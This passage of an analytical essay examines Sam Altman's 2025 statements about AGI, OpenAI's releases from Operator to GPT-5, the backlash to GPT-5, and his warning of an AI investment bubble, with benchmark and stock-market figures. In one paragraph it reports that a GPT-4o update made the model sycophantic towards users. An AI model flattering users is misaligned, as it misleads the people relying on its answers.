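No one can check the last clause, because expectations of AI have no unit to divide by a hundred. If a follower believed there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would release AGI in February, dividing by a hundred gives 0.5%, which is sensible. If another follower expected AGI in one month and applied "100x" to the time, the wait would become a hundred months, which puts AGI in May 2033. That is more than four years after the end of Trump's term, and Altman had just said AGI would probably arrive within that term. Someone who took his "probably" to mean a 60% chance by January 2029, which is a reasonable reading, would have to cut that to 0.6%.

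Altman didn't mean "cut your expectations 100x" literally. "100x" is start-up idiom for "a lot", and he was addressing people who believed the rumours. But he posted it to all his followers, without saying whose expectations were too high or what the right ones were. A follower who had ignored the rumours would have been wrong to lower their expectations at all.

### Whether the post contradicts the essay

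Taken literally, Altman's "cut your expectations 100x" post doesn't contradict his claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, because a company can know how to build something before it has built it. The post also barely changes the forecast he had given Bloomberg of AGI during Trump's term. If we spread a 60% chance of AGI evenly over the term's 48 months, each month gets 1.25%, so ruling out February 2025 lowers the forecast by about one percentage point.

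The two messages leave most readers with opposite impressions, even though one person could honestly believe both. Readers who learn that a company knows how to build AGI and has turned to what comes after it will think AGI is nearly finished, and will readily believe that a breakthrough is weeks away. Being told to cut their expectations a hundredfold will make them assume that the company has backed away from that claim.

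The essay's claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI is harder to reconcile with Brown's post, which said that plenty of research problems were still unsolved. Brown may have been thinking mainly of superintelligence, or Altman may have meant that OpenAI had found a direction it trusted but still had much of the research to do. The second reading fits what Altman wrote about how much the company didn't know, but it makes "we know how to build AGI" a much weaker claim than it sounds.

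### Damping hype he had fed, or denying a rumour

On the day of the post, Nolan described Altman in Fortune as trying to quell a viral rumour that OpenAI had already secretly achieved AGI. Meyer wrote in the magazine's AI newsletter the next day that if Altman was so opposed to hype, he might want to "take himself aside" over the six-word story, which came across as a strong hint.

The wording favours Nolan's account of what Altman was doing. "Nor have we built it" addresses the rumour of a secret AGI, and "next month" addresses the Axios report of an announcement in the coming weeks. Altman wasn't retracting anything in his essay, where he had claimed only to know how to build AGI and had given no release date.

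The evidence is also fairly good for Meyer's charge about where the rumour came from. Branwen relied partly on Altman's claim to know how to build AGI, and Nolan reported that fans had been reading recent teasers by OpenAI employees as signs of AGI. Altman's posts were among the causes, along with his staff's posts, the o3 results, Axios' unnamed sources and strangers on X who made things up. Nobody can say how much of the blame is his. The six-word story is weaker evidence than Meyer suggests, because Altman explained within minutes that it was partly about uncertainty. Altman's essay is stronger evidence, but Meyer didn't mention it.

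Both accounts can be true, because Altman corrected a false rumour that his own language had helped to make believable. But he invites criticism by blaming "Twitter hype", as though OpenAI had nothing to do with it. Brown at least described the problem as vague hype, which fits some of his colleagues' posts as well as strangers' posts.

### What OpenAI released in the next six weeks

The "cool stuff" began to arrive three days later, after Altman had appeared with Trump to announce Stargate, a data-centre project.

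| Date | Release | A result or description |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Operator, an agent that uses a web browser | 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks; people score 72.4% |
| 31 January | o3-mini, a small reasoning model | 13.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge |
| 2 February | Deep research, an agent that writes reports from online sources | 26.6% on the same exam, with web browsing |
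| 27 February | GPT-4.5, a chat model | OpenAI's largest model so far, without step-by-step reasoning |

Operator can type, click and scroll on web pages to do things like order groceries. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced it as a research preview for American subscribers to the Pro plan. Willison's *Introducing Operator* (2025) put the plan's price at $200 a month and noted that OpenAI was calling Operator its first agent. Willison also thought it looked very similar to a demonstration by Anthropic three months earlier. Operator's score on the OSWorld test, reported in Kowatek's *OpenAI launches Operator, an AI agent that can operate your computer*, was apparently a record, but it still failed most of the tasks. It did much better on live shopping and map sites, scoring 87% on the WebVoyager test, but succeeded at complex text editing only 40% of the time.

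At the Washington briefing on 30 January, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its product chief, Kevin Weil, was also due to give an off-the-record demonstration of coming products. Axios' *AI+* (2025) called this the first time OpenAI had previewed new technology for American officials before its release. The technology was deep research. *OpenAI unveils AI tool that can do research online*, a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, describes Weil asking the tool to brief a Senate staff member for an imagined hearing on Albert Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. It produced a report on Einstein's background and personality, and five questions for a senator to ask him.

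Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, was in the audience and wrote of a "wholly unimpressive preview" of technology that other laboratories seemed to have shown already, as quoted in *Sam Altman's changing pitch to Washington* (2025). Cass is not a neutral judge of software, since he is an economist and also disliked OpenAI's policy advice. But unlike Axios' readers, he had seen the technology, and it did not alarm him.

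Deep research was a bigger advance than Cass allowed. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that it scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has more than 3,000 questions in over a hundred subjects, while OpenAI's o1 scored 9.1%. The comparison favours deep research because it could browse the web and run code during the exam. The gain was much smaller on GAIA, a test of practical questions where the previous record-holder also used tools. Deep research scored 67.4% on its first attempts, against the old record of 63.6%. OpenAI warned that the tool might fail to tell authoritative information from rumours and often conveyed its uncertainty badly.

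These releases matched part of the Axios report. One of its examples of a super-agent was a tool that searches thousands of sources for a financial analysis, and deep research could work through hundreds of sources in five to thirty minutes. Another was an agent that designs, tests and delivers new payment software on request, which neither Operator nor deep research came close to doing. Axios' sources were right that an agent was coming within weeks, but it was not "a true replacement for human workers".

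Altman's denials in the post held up. OpenAI called deep research "a significant step toward" AGI, which implies that the company didn't think it had reached AGI yet. His advice to cut expectations was right for anyone who had expected AGI in February, but the factor of 100 was too large, since a tool that did hours of research in minutes was far more than a hundredth of what Axios had described. His claim to know how to build AGI remained untested. Deep research ran on a version of o3, so it showed that the reasoning models were still improving, but six weeks of progress couldn't show how far that improvement would go.

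Finally, Altman mixed praise with warning again when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Quartz reported that he called it the first model that felt like talking to a thoughtful person, but also "giant" and "expensive", and said it wouldn't crush benchmarks. OpenAI seemed unsure how modest to be. Its white paper first described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier AI model", but the company deleted the line within hours, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*. Altman's remark about benchmarks also lowered expectations, but it was far more useful than "100x" because it was about a specific product and kind of test, and anyone could check the scores.

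## August 2025: the launch of GPT-5 and the retreat from the term AGI

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. The company's followers had waited a long time for a new version number, and many read a great deal into it. Gary Marcus, who had accused OpenAI of stage-managing the o3 demonstration, had assumed that the company would save the name for something remarkable. Marcus wrote in *GPT-5* that "loads of people" seemed sincerely to expect the model to be AGI.

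Altman had encouraged some of these hopes. But he also told reporters before the launch that GPT-5 was not AGI, and by the day after it he had called the term not very useful. The timing matters because both remarks are easily mistaken for excuses he made once people disliked the product.

### The build-up

On 19 July, Altman announced that an experimental OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with problems that many professional mathematicians can't solve. In the same post, he lowered expectations of GPT-5. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's massive GPT-5 upgrade could be a lock for August* (2025) quoted him as saying that GPT-5 was coming soon but that he wanted to "set accurate expectations". The blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quoted his statement that OpenAI didn't plan to release a model with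 gold-medal ability "for many months", and concluded that GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI already had in-house.

By "this is an experimental model," Altman meant the mathematics model, though a hasty reader could have thought he meant GPT-5, which he had named just before. The warning was still specific enough to check, as was his remark about GPT-4.5 and benchmarks.

Four days later, the comedian Theo Von released an interview with Altman, This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025). Altman said that while testing GPT-5 that morning, he had given it a question someone had emailed him, which he didn't quite understand. He said the model answered it perfectly, and he sat back in his chair and felt "useless relative to the AI". The online transcript has no speaker labels, but Business Today's *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions* (2025) also attributes the remark to him. Altman gave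 neither the question nor the answer, so listeners couldn't judge how impressive this was. He also told Von that he got over the feeling quickly and moved on.

Later in the conversation, Von wondered whether people would end up working for the smartest thing in the room. Altman (it is almost certainly him) replied that GPT-5 was already "smarter than us in almost every way" and "yet, here we are". He went on to argue that what people can do, and what they care about, is still very different from what AI can do. Without that qualification, his remark about GPT-5 would be a very bold claim. He also compared the mood of people who work on AI to that of the scientists who watched the first atomic bomb test in 1945, but he was talking about the whole field, not GPT-5.

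When Von asked what the companies were racing towards, Altman said he had no finish line in mind. He compared AI benchmarks to the contest over computer processor speeds, which buyers eventually stopped caring about, and said people now looked more at who was getting value from a model. OpenAI published a long list of benchmark scores when it launched GPT-5 two weeks later.

Shortly before the launch, Altman posted a still of the Death Star from the *Star Wars* film *Rogue One*. Marcus reported that it got almost six million views. The post contained no testable claim, but it did not help keep expectations accurate.

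### "A PhD-level expert" that was not AGI

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, reported that Altman claimed PhD-level ability for GPT-5 at a press briefing on Wednesday 6 August. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes him as saying before the launch that such a model would have been "pretty much unimaginable" at any earlier time in history. In the 7 August livestream, he said GPT-3 had been like talking to a high school student and its successor perhaps like talking to a college student. In Marcus's transcription, he said GPT-5 was like "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

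OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), was more careful. It promises "expert-level intelligence" at the top, but the phrase about PhDs comes in a passage on the model's manner, which says that using GPT-5 should feel like chatting with a helpful friend who has PhD-level intelligence. The announcement also reports an internal test of knowledge work in more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and engineering. GPT-5, when it reasoned at length, was comparable to or better than experts in roughly half of cases, which is impressive but far short of expertise in "anything".

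"PhD level" is also an odd measure. People earn doctorates for years of original work on a narrow problem, whereas most of the tests in the announcement consist of questions with known answers. Altman told the video journalist Cleo Abram in Huge Conversations' *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), published on 8 August, that AI systems were superhuman on one-minute tasks but had a long way to go on thousand-hour ones, which he called "a real weak point". A doctorate takes several thousand hours, so by his own account GPT-5 couldn't do the work required for a PhD, even though it could answer questions like someone who has one.

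At the press briefing, Semafor reported, Altman was quick to say that GPT-5 was not AGI, though he called it "a significant step along the path". Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that it was "missing something quite important". It chiefly lacked the ability to go on learning. OpenAI trains a model, releases it and then leaves it unchanged until the next version. GPT-5 would therefore not get better at a job with experience, as a new employee does, unless the software around it saved some notes and fed them back in. ScienceAlert quotes Altman as telling reporters that learning from new things after release "feels like it should be part of an AGI".

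In the same briefing, Altman described GPT-5 as "clearly a model that is generally intelligent". Few listeners could be expected to distinguish that from artificial general intelligence. The condition that separated the two was continuous learning, which OpenAI's earlier published definitions, in its charter and "Three Observations", do not mention. Adding it made the standard for AGI harder to meet when a looser one would have helped to sell the product.

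Altman lowered expectations in these remarks before the public had the model, so they can't have been a response to the backlash. His interview with Abram was almost as early. She had used GPT-5 for only a couple of hours when he told her it was "quite remarkable in many ways, quite limited in others". He also predicted that people would be blown away by it and then want it to do more, and he was right about the second part.

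### The scores

OpenAI claimed a new record on each of these tests:

| Test | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics, without tools | 94.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software projects | 74.9% |
| MMMU | Questions that combine text and images | 84.2% |
| HealthBench Hard | Difficult health conversations | 46.2% |
| GPQA | Extremely difficult science questions, without tools | 88.4% (GPT-5 pro) |

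These were strong results for August 2025, though later models have surpassed them. OpenAI also reported that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

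All of the main scores came from GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort setting, which OpenAI described as the upper bound of what a user might experience. Most people who used ChatGPT that week didn't get that setting.

### What people disliked

Much of the anger was about the loss of older models rather than GPT-5's abilities. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for signed-in users in place of five older models, including GPT-4o, which many people liked and some were attached to. Two days after the launch, Marcus reported that 3,000 people had signed a petition to get an older model back. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, put the number at more than 4,000 within days. ChatGPT already had over 300 million weekly users at the start of the year, so that is at most one in 75,000, though not everyone who was annoyed would have signed. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o. Roytburg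 (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributed the reversal to complaints about the new model's colder persona.

OpenAI had partly intended the change of tone. An update to GPT-4o earlier in the year had made it sycophantic, and the company trained GPT-5 to be less so. On prompts designed to elicit flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI warned in its announcement that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. People who found GPT-5 cold had therefore noticed a real change, but it was not evidence that progress towards AGI had stalled. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* compared their reaction to a mock funeral held in San Francisco less than two weeks earlier for Claude 3 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model. One mourner wondered whether everything about them had come from listening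 to it.

Another complaint was that users often couldn't tell which model had answered them. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models behind a router, software that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had promoted the router at the press briefing as a fix for OpenAI's confusing list of models. But the models differed in ability. Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, who pointed out that GPT-5 at high effort ranked first on Artificial Analysis, an independent ranking, while GPT-5 at minimal effort ranked below the older GPT-4.1. Two people could ask "GPT-5" the same question, get a very good answer and a poor one, and both describe the model honestly. This probably explains much of why the model landed "with a thud" despite high scores and praise from early testers, which Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025)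 found puzzling.

People who did judge GPT-5's ability gave it mixed but not terrible reviews. Newport thought it marginally better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5*, agreed that the release was botched and overhyped, and that the jump was smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he considered at least two of the three main versions the best in their class and worried that people would now overreact in the other direction. A University of Edinburgh article rejected the PhD comparison, arguing that the model could not tell whether its output was accurate.

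Traders on the betting site Polymarket also lowered OpenAI's odds of having the best model at the end of August from 75% to 14% within an hour, according to Marcus. The bet was on which company would be ahead three weeks later, so the drop is some evidence about OpenAI's lead but very little about how close anyone was to AGI.

### Marcus's criticism and Altman's reply

Marcus conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model". It got several of his first questions right and had overcome a well-known difficulty with counting letters. But he called it barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released the month before, and noted that it did worse on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. He also collected examples of GPT-5 still breaking the rules of chess and still producing pictures with the parts of objects in the wrong places, although some people replied that an older model was drawing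 the pictures.

He argued that these faults arise because language models do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on cases that don't. He cited a new study from Arizona State University that found this pattern in models that reason step by step. If so, making the same kind of model bigger won't produce AGI, and researchers will need to add explicit models of the world. He concluded that the field had hit the wall he had predicted in 2022.

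Marcus's examples are good evidence against "expert in anything", since a chess expert doesn't make illegal moves. They are weaker evidence that AI had stopped improving, because later models may not share these faults, and Marcus had just listed one that OpenAI had fixed. Thirteen months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Fried reported that it brought agents closer to doing complex professional work by themselves, so AI had kept improving after August 2025. Marcus's narrower claim, that scaling alone won't reach AGI, is harder for outsiders to settle, because the laboratories have changed their methods as well as the size of their models.

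Marcus was more persuasive about Altman, writing that people might have been fine with an incremental update if Altman had not "kept hinting at the moon". thezvi rated the model much more highly but also thought the release was overhyped. However, Marcus went too far in treating everything Altman had said as hype. His article quotes the PhD claim and January's "we know how to build AGI" but doesn't mention that Altman had told reporters before the launch that GPT-5 wasn't AGI.

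Altman answered his critics some weeks later in Wired. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Defends GPT-5* reports that he said the early reaction had focused on user experience and technical hiccups and missed the model's value to science, where researchers in physics, biology and mathematics were already using it. He had told Abram in August that he was most excited about getting a pretty good answer to almost any hard scientific or technical question, so he did not invent this defence afterwards. But it does little to answer the people who complained, because on the livestream he had offered everyone an on-demand expert in whatever area they needed, and they were entitled to judge GPT-5 by their own questions.

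### "Not a super useful term"

In the week GPT-5 launched, Altman said of AGI on CNBC's *Squawk Box*, "I think it's not a super useful term." Sun (2025) wrote in *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance* on Tuesday 12 August that he had said it the week before. Because the programme airs on weekdays, he must have spoken by Friday 8 August, at most a day after GPT-5's public release.

His main reason, according to The Daily Upside's *Big Tech’s AGI Dreams Overshadowed by Smaller, In-Demand AI Advances*, was that different companies define AGI differently. Sun adds that rapid progress makes the term harder to define. Both points are fair, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* found limited agreement on the meaning of AGI and no clear way to measure it. But OpenAI has had its own definition since 2018, and Altman could have said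 how GPT-5 measured up to it. Only days earlier he had called the model a significant step towards AGI, a claim that is hard to assess without a clear definition of the term.

Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, contrasted the CNBC remark with Altman's January claim to know how to build AGI. Together, the two quotations suggest that he dropped the term because GPT-5 had disappointed people.

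Altman was already criticizing the term AGI before GPT-5 launched, so the launch probably doesn't explain his retreat from it. He called the term "badly overloaded" in November 2024 and "very sloppy" in January 2025. On 2 June, nine weeks before the launch, he spoke at a conference held by the data company Snowflake (the date is from the video channel Techusiness). AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025) quotes him there as saying that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter", since people define the term differently and the same person often defines it in more than one way. TechRadar (2025) reported that when asked for a definition, he said that expectations keep adjusting. His opinion of the term had barely changed by August, but journalists could now connect it with a disappointing launch.

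The Snowflake remark doesn't fully refute the charge. OpenAI may well have known by June roughly how good GPT-5 would be, and a chief executive who expects a modest product has a reason to play down the milestone early. But that would be a different accusation, and nothing Altman said in June or August shows it to be true. It is also hard to reconcile with the livestream, where he set very high expectations.

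### Forecasting without the word

In January, Altman had said AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term. If AGI isn't a useful term, it's no longer clear what event would fulfill that prediction, and he didn't say on CNBC whether he still stood by it. A listener could still judge it by the charter's definition, but Altman could reply that he never cared much for definitions. OpenAI could also start using the word again when it suited the company, as Brockman did in September 2026. This would let the company call a success AGI after the fact but dismiss a failure on the grounds that the term was never useful.

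Altman's retreat from the term AGI weakens his forecasts less than it seems to, because the event they predicted was already so vague. A clearer event would improve them, and several things he said that summer would make better events to forecast than any of OpenAI's five levels.

A tester could check for continuous learning by teaching a released model the rules of an unfamiliar job and checking a month later whether it had improved with practice. The tester would first have to decide whether saved notes count as learning. Altman told Abram that ChatGPT's memory feature had learned a great deal about him, and a generous judge might call that learning after release.

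Altman also came close to a complete forecast in that interview. Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, had sent in a question about when a general-purpose language model would make a significant scientific discovery outside mathematics. Altman said he would bet that by late 2027 most people would agree it had happened, then illustrated his answer with mathematics, which Collison had excluded. The prediction has an event and a deadline, and a survey could settle whether most people agree. But it lacks a probability, and "significant" is vague, as Altman admitted.

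The illustration is still useful because it measures tasks by how long they take an expert. A year earlier, he said, models could do competition problems that take a professional between a few seconds and a few minutes. The Olympiad problems take about an hour and a half each, and an important new theorem might take a thousand hours. If "a few minutes" means three, models had improved by a factor of 30 in a year and needed to improve by another factor of about 670 to prove such a theorem. At the same pace, that would take just under two years, until the middle of 2027. If it means ten minutes, the yearly factor is only nine and the estimate moves to the middle of 2028. A forecaster would also need to specify which tasks count and how often the model must succeed, but people can at least debate those choices with data.

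Altman described a different kind of event to Von, the point when OpenAI would rather give its research computers to an AI that does research than to its own staff. That decision would badly hurt the company if it were wrong, so it would be better evidence than any interview, but outsiders would learn of it only if OpenAI told them.

The internal test of 40 occupations is the closest substitute for the charter's definition because it covers paid work. If GPT-5 could match or beat experts in roughly half of cases, it was close to the charter's threshold of "most economically valuable work", yet Altman was sure it wasn't AGI. Either the test was much easier than the jobs it was based on, or he was using a stricter standard than the charter's. Outsiders would have to see the tasks and grade the answers themselves to find out which.

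## August 2025: the warning of an AI bubble

On 14 August 2025, a week after the GPT-5 launch, Altman had dinner with about ten technology reporters whom OpenAI had invited to Dalida, a Mediterranean restaurant in San Francisco. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, came too, and everything said before dessert was on the record. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* noted that technology companies rarely offer their chief executives on such terms, and interpreted the invitation as damage control after the angry reception of GPT-5. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5*, thought OpenAI was also pitching itself as a company that would outgrow ChatGPT. Altman talked about buying Google's Chrome browser and backing a brain-implant start-up. He also said that investors were overexcited about AI.

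### Several versions of the same evening

The reporters' quotations differ in small ways. The restaurant was loud, and Platformer's columnist relied on handwritten notes because a phone had not picked up parts of the conversation clearly. Platformer quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI "definitely screwed some things up" in the GPT-5 rollout, while the headline on Roytburg's article has "totally screwed up".

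The news accounts differ in substance on one point. According to Platformer, Altman said that revenue from OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch, but Axios and Zeff both reported that traffic had doubled. Traffic can double while revenue barely moves, for instance if customers switch to a cheaper model, so someone who read only one account could misjudge how well OpenAI was doing.

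Altman's famous remarks about a bubble come mostly from The Verge, and other outlets copied them from its report. Axios and Zeff also attended the dinner, but neither mentioned the remarks in the accounts they published the next day, so they apparently didn't consider the warning part of the evening's main news.

### What he said about prices

Altman compared the mood around AI with the dotcom boom of the 1990s, when the prices of internet companies soared and then crashed. In a bubble, he said, "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth", which in the dotcom years was that the internet mattered. He said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time.

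*Wall Street isn’t worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman called some start-up valuations "insane", citing companies with a staff of three that were raising hundreds of millions of dollars. He expected some investors to get "very burnt" but thought the long-term value of AI would outweigh the losses. "Someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money," he said, in remarks reported by The Verge and quoted by Fortune (2025). He added that nobody knew who, and that a lot of people would make a phenomenal amount.

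Altman evidently knew how his warning would sound. He said "bubble" three times in 15 seconds, then urged the reporters not to write a story about it (Edwards, 2025, *Sam Altman might be right*).

Language Log's *The AI Bubble?* quotes a passage from The Verge that took Altman's remarks as an admission that AI was in a bubble. That's a fair reading, but the admission was about what investors were paying, and Altman withdrew nothing he had said about AGI. At the same dinner he rejected the idea that progress had hit a wall, telling the reporters that models were "still getting better at a rapid rate" and that OpenAI had a very strong research plan. His only deflating statement about capability was that models had "already saturated the chat use case" and wouldn't get much better at it. This implies little about AGI, since a system that can barely improve at conversation may still be able to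 improve a lot at other work.

It is less clear whose prices he meant. "Investors as a whole" included the people then preparing to buy OpenAI shares at a valuation of $500 billion, but his only example was tiny start-ups. Investors could have read the warning narrowly, as a reason to avoid three-person companies, or broadly, as a reason to sell shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI.

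Wall Street disagreed with Altman less than Nolan's headline suggests. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told her that AI would push technology shares up for at least two to three years, and that this was "a 1996 moment", not a 1999 one. But he acknowledged that there could be froth among private companies, the source of Altman's example. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners advised clients to stay fully invested, especially in the largest technology companies. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, had argued a month earlier that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued than their counterparts at the height of the dotcom boom. His claim was stronger and more precise than Altman's, and it covered the companies Saperstein was recommending.

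### Trillions for data centres

Altman also told the reporters to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars on data center construction" before long. He said economists would call this crazy and reckless, and OpenAI would ask them to let it go ahead. He suspected the company could design a new kind of financial instrument to pay for it.

Altman justified the spending by saying that customers already wanted more than OpenAI could supply. In Axios's account, OpenAI "can spend $300 billion and sell $400 billion in services", and would keep disappointing people without the data centres. Those sales would exceed the spending by a third, before running costs, but Altman gave no dates for either sum. Edwards quotes a JPMorgan note that put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $13 billion, so annual sales would have to grow about thirtyfold to reach $400 billion.

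Altman also said that OpenAI made a profit on inference (running its models for customers) and would be very profitable if it didn't pay to train new models. But he admitted that it would always be training the next model, so the profit is partly hypothetical. He thought OpenAI could probably run at a profit and stay ahead if it had to.

The spending plan is compatible with his warning about prices, but in practice the warning could undermine the plan. OpenAI couldn't pay for trillions of dollars of construction out of its revenue, so it needed investors and lenders to stay enthusiastic. If they acted on his warning, the data centres would be among the first projects to lose funding.

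### The stock market in the following week

The Verge published its story on Friday 15 August. The S&P 500 closed roughly flat on Monday, near its record high. Technology shares fell sharply on Tuesday but recovered most of the loss by the end of the week.

| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite (mostly technology) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 19 August | −0.59% | −1.46% |
| Wednesday 20 August | −0.24% | −0.67% |
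| Friday 22 August | +1.52% | +1.88% |
| Whole week | Up | −0.6% |

That Tuesday, shares in Nvidia fell 3.5%, in Oracle 5.9% and in Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, 9.4%, according to *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (Nusca, 2025). Shares in Asia also fell, with SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, down more than 7%.

Nolan (2025) attributed the fall in U.S. tech stocks "in part" to an MIT report and wrote that Altman's comments had "potentially deepened" it. The article's headline, *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, was less careful and put Altman first among the causes. The MIT researchers had concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, though they blamed the way companies used the models more than the models themselves.

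Other accounts gave other causes. NBC News Clone's *Nasdaq tumbles as Jackson Hole jitters hit tech stocks* led with worry about a speech that Jerome Powell, the US Federal Reserve chair, was due to give that Friday. It also quoted a strategist who thought investors were taking profits in technology and moving the money into other sectors. Particle.news' *AI Stocks Slide Again as Palantir Leads Declines and Fed Focus Intensifies* pointed to Citron Research, which had repeated its view that Palantir was far too expensive.

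The timing suggests that Altman's remarks were not the main cause of Tuesday's fall. Traders usually react to news about the most heavily traded shares within minutes, and they had all of Monday, and probably much of the Friday before, to react to his remarks. Citron's criticism better explains why Palantir fell almost three times as far as Nvidia. Six of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose on Tuesday, which is consistent with investors moving money between shares rather than out of them altogether. That Friday, Powell hinted at a cut in interest rates and share prices jumped. Reuters' *Dow notches record high as Wall Street cheers Powell's speech* (2025) reported that an index of chip makers gained 2.7% that day. Lower rates do make distant profits worth more today, but a hint from Powell would be unlikely to change investors' minds if they believed AI companies were overpriced.

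Altman's remark may still have affected the market. NBC News Clone reported that some people in the market had raised concerns about AI shares after reading it. But nobody has separated its effect from those of the other causes, and it is hard to see how anyone could with so many in one week.

The next bad day for these shares, 29 August, had more obvious causes. Edwards (2025), in *Tech stocks head south*, reported that Marvell, a chip company, lost 19% after its chief executive forecast flat data-centre revenue for the coming quarter. Nvidia had just reported slower growth in its own data-centre business, and the Chinese company Alibaba had unveiled a rival chip.

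### Booms and busts at Abilene

In September, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, repeated Altman's argument. He said on a Verge podcast that AI would transform the economy and that "we're also in a bubble", and he saw no contradiction between the two.

On 23 September Altman showed reporters the first Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI had just announced plans that would use 17 gigawatts of electricity and cost about $850 billion, at roughly $50 billion a site. Newsio's *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s $850 billion in planned buildouts* (2025), a copy of a CNBC article, reports that he acknowledged people were worried and called this "a very natural thing". He again said that smart people would get overexcited and that people would lose a lot of money, but this time he added that companies "also get burned on underinvesting" if they don't have enough capacity.

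O'Brien (2025) quoted similar remarks from the same visit in *Sam Altman on AI bubble*. Altman expected "booms and busts" over the coming decades but was confident of unprecedented economic growth over the whole period. O'Brien described him as trying to dismiss concerns about a bubble, whereas a month earlier reporters had presented nearly the same opinion as a warning. The setting had changed more than his opinion had, since he was now speaking in Abilene at a data center he would have to pay for.

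He also admitted in Texas that "we'll make some dumb capital allocations". Fortune's headline on O'Brien's article gave this as "People make some dumb capital allocations", which attributes the mistakes to everyone else instead of OpenAI.

Critics worried that the money was moving in a circle. Nvidia invests in OpenAI's project, the project runs on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia counts the chip sales as revenue. Investors see the revenue and pay more for Nvidia's shares, which makes it easier for Nvidia to invest again. If customers don't eventually pay enough for AI to cover the cost of the chips, several companies lose money at once. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, replied that big technology booms had always needed this kind of cooperation.

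By early November OpenAI had made about $1.4 trillion in commitments, against expected 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, according to NBC News Clone's *OpenAI's Sam Altman backtracks on CFO's government 'backstop' talk*. That is more than a hundred years of sales at that rate. When the investor Brad Gerstner asked on a podcast how OpenAI would pay, Altman answered "Enough" and said plenty of people would love to buy its shares. He later conceded that the question was legitimate. OpenAI had gone a long way toward promising the trillions Altman had spoken of in August, but it was much further from having spent them.

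### Who loses, how much and by when

"Someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money" has little value as a forecast, because it was almost certain to come true. If 100 AI start-ups each had a 99% chance of paying their investors back, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 63%. With a 90% chance each, it would be 99.997%. Real start-ups do much worse than that, and there are far more than 100 of them. Their results also depend partly on shared factors, such as the price of chips, but this mostly affects how many fail together.

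The prediction would have come true even without a bubble, because some investors lose money and others make it in ordinary years too. Since it was almost as likely to be true outside a bubble as in one, it couldn't help a listener decide whether there was a bubble. Altman also said "we don't know who," leaving out the one detail investors would have wanted.

His claim that investors as a whole were overexcited has more content because it could be wrong, but testing it would require a group of companies, a measure and a date. He could have given a 70% chance that an equal investment in each of the 50 most valuable AI companies of August 2025 would be worth less after five years than the same money in a fund that tracks the whole stock market. Anyone could check that in August 2030, although the private companies would need a fair valuation. For the start-ups, he could have predicted that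 investors would lose half their money by the end of 2028 in most AI companies that had fewer than ten employees in August 2025 and had raised at least $100 million.

How the warning looks in early December 2026 depends on which version we choose.

| Version of the warning | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone loses a lot on an AI company | True within days: Palantir fell 9.4% on 19 August 2025 |
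| Investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, lose half their money by the end of 2026 | Almost certainly false |
| Most investors in tiny, expensive start-ups lose money | Unclear, since Altman named no companies and no date |
| AI companies as a group earn too little to justify their 2025 prices | Still open |

### The bubble question in December 2026

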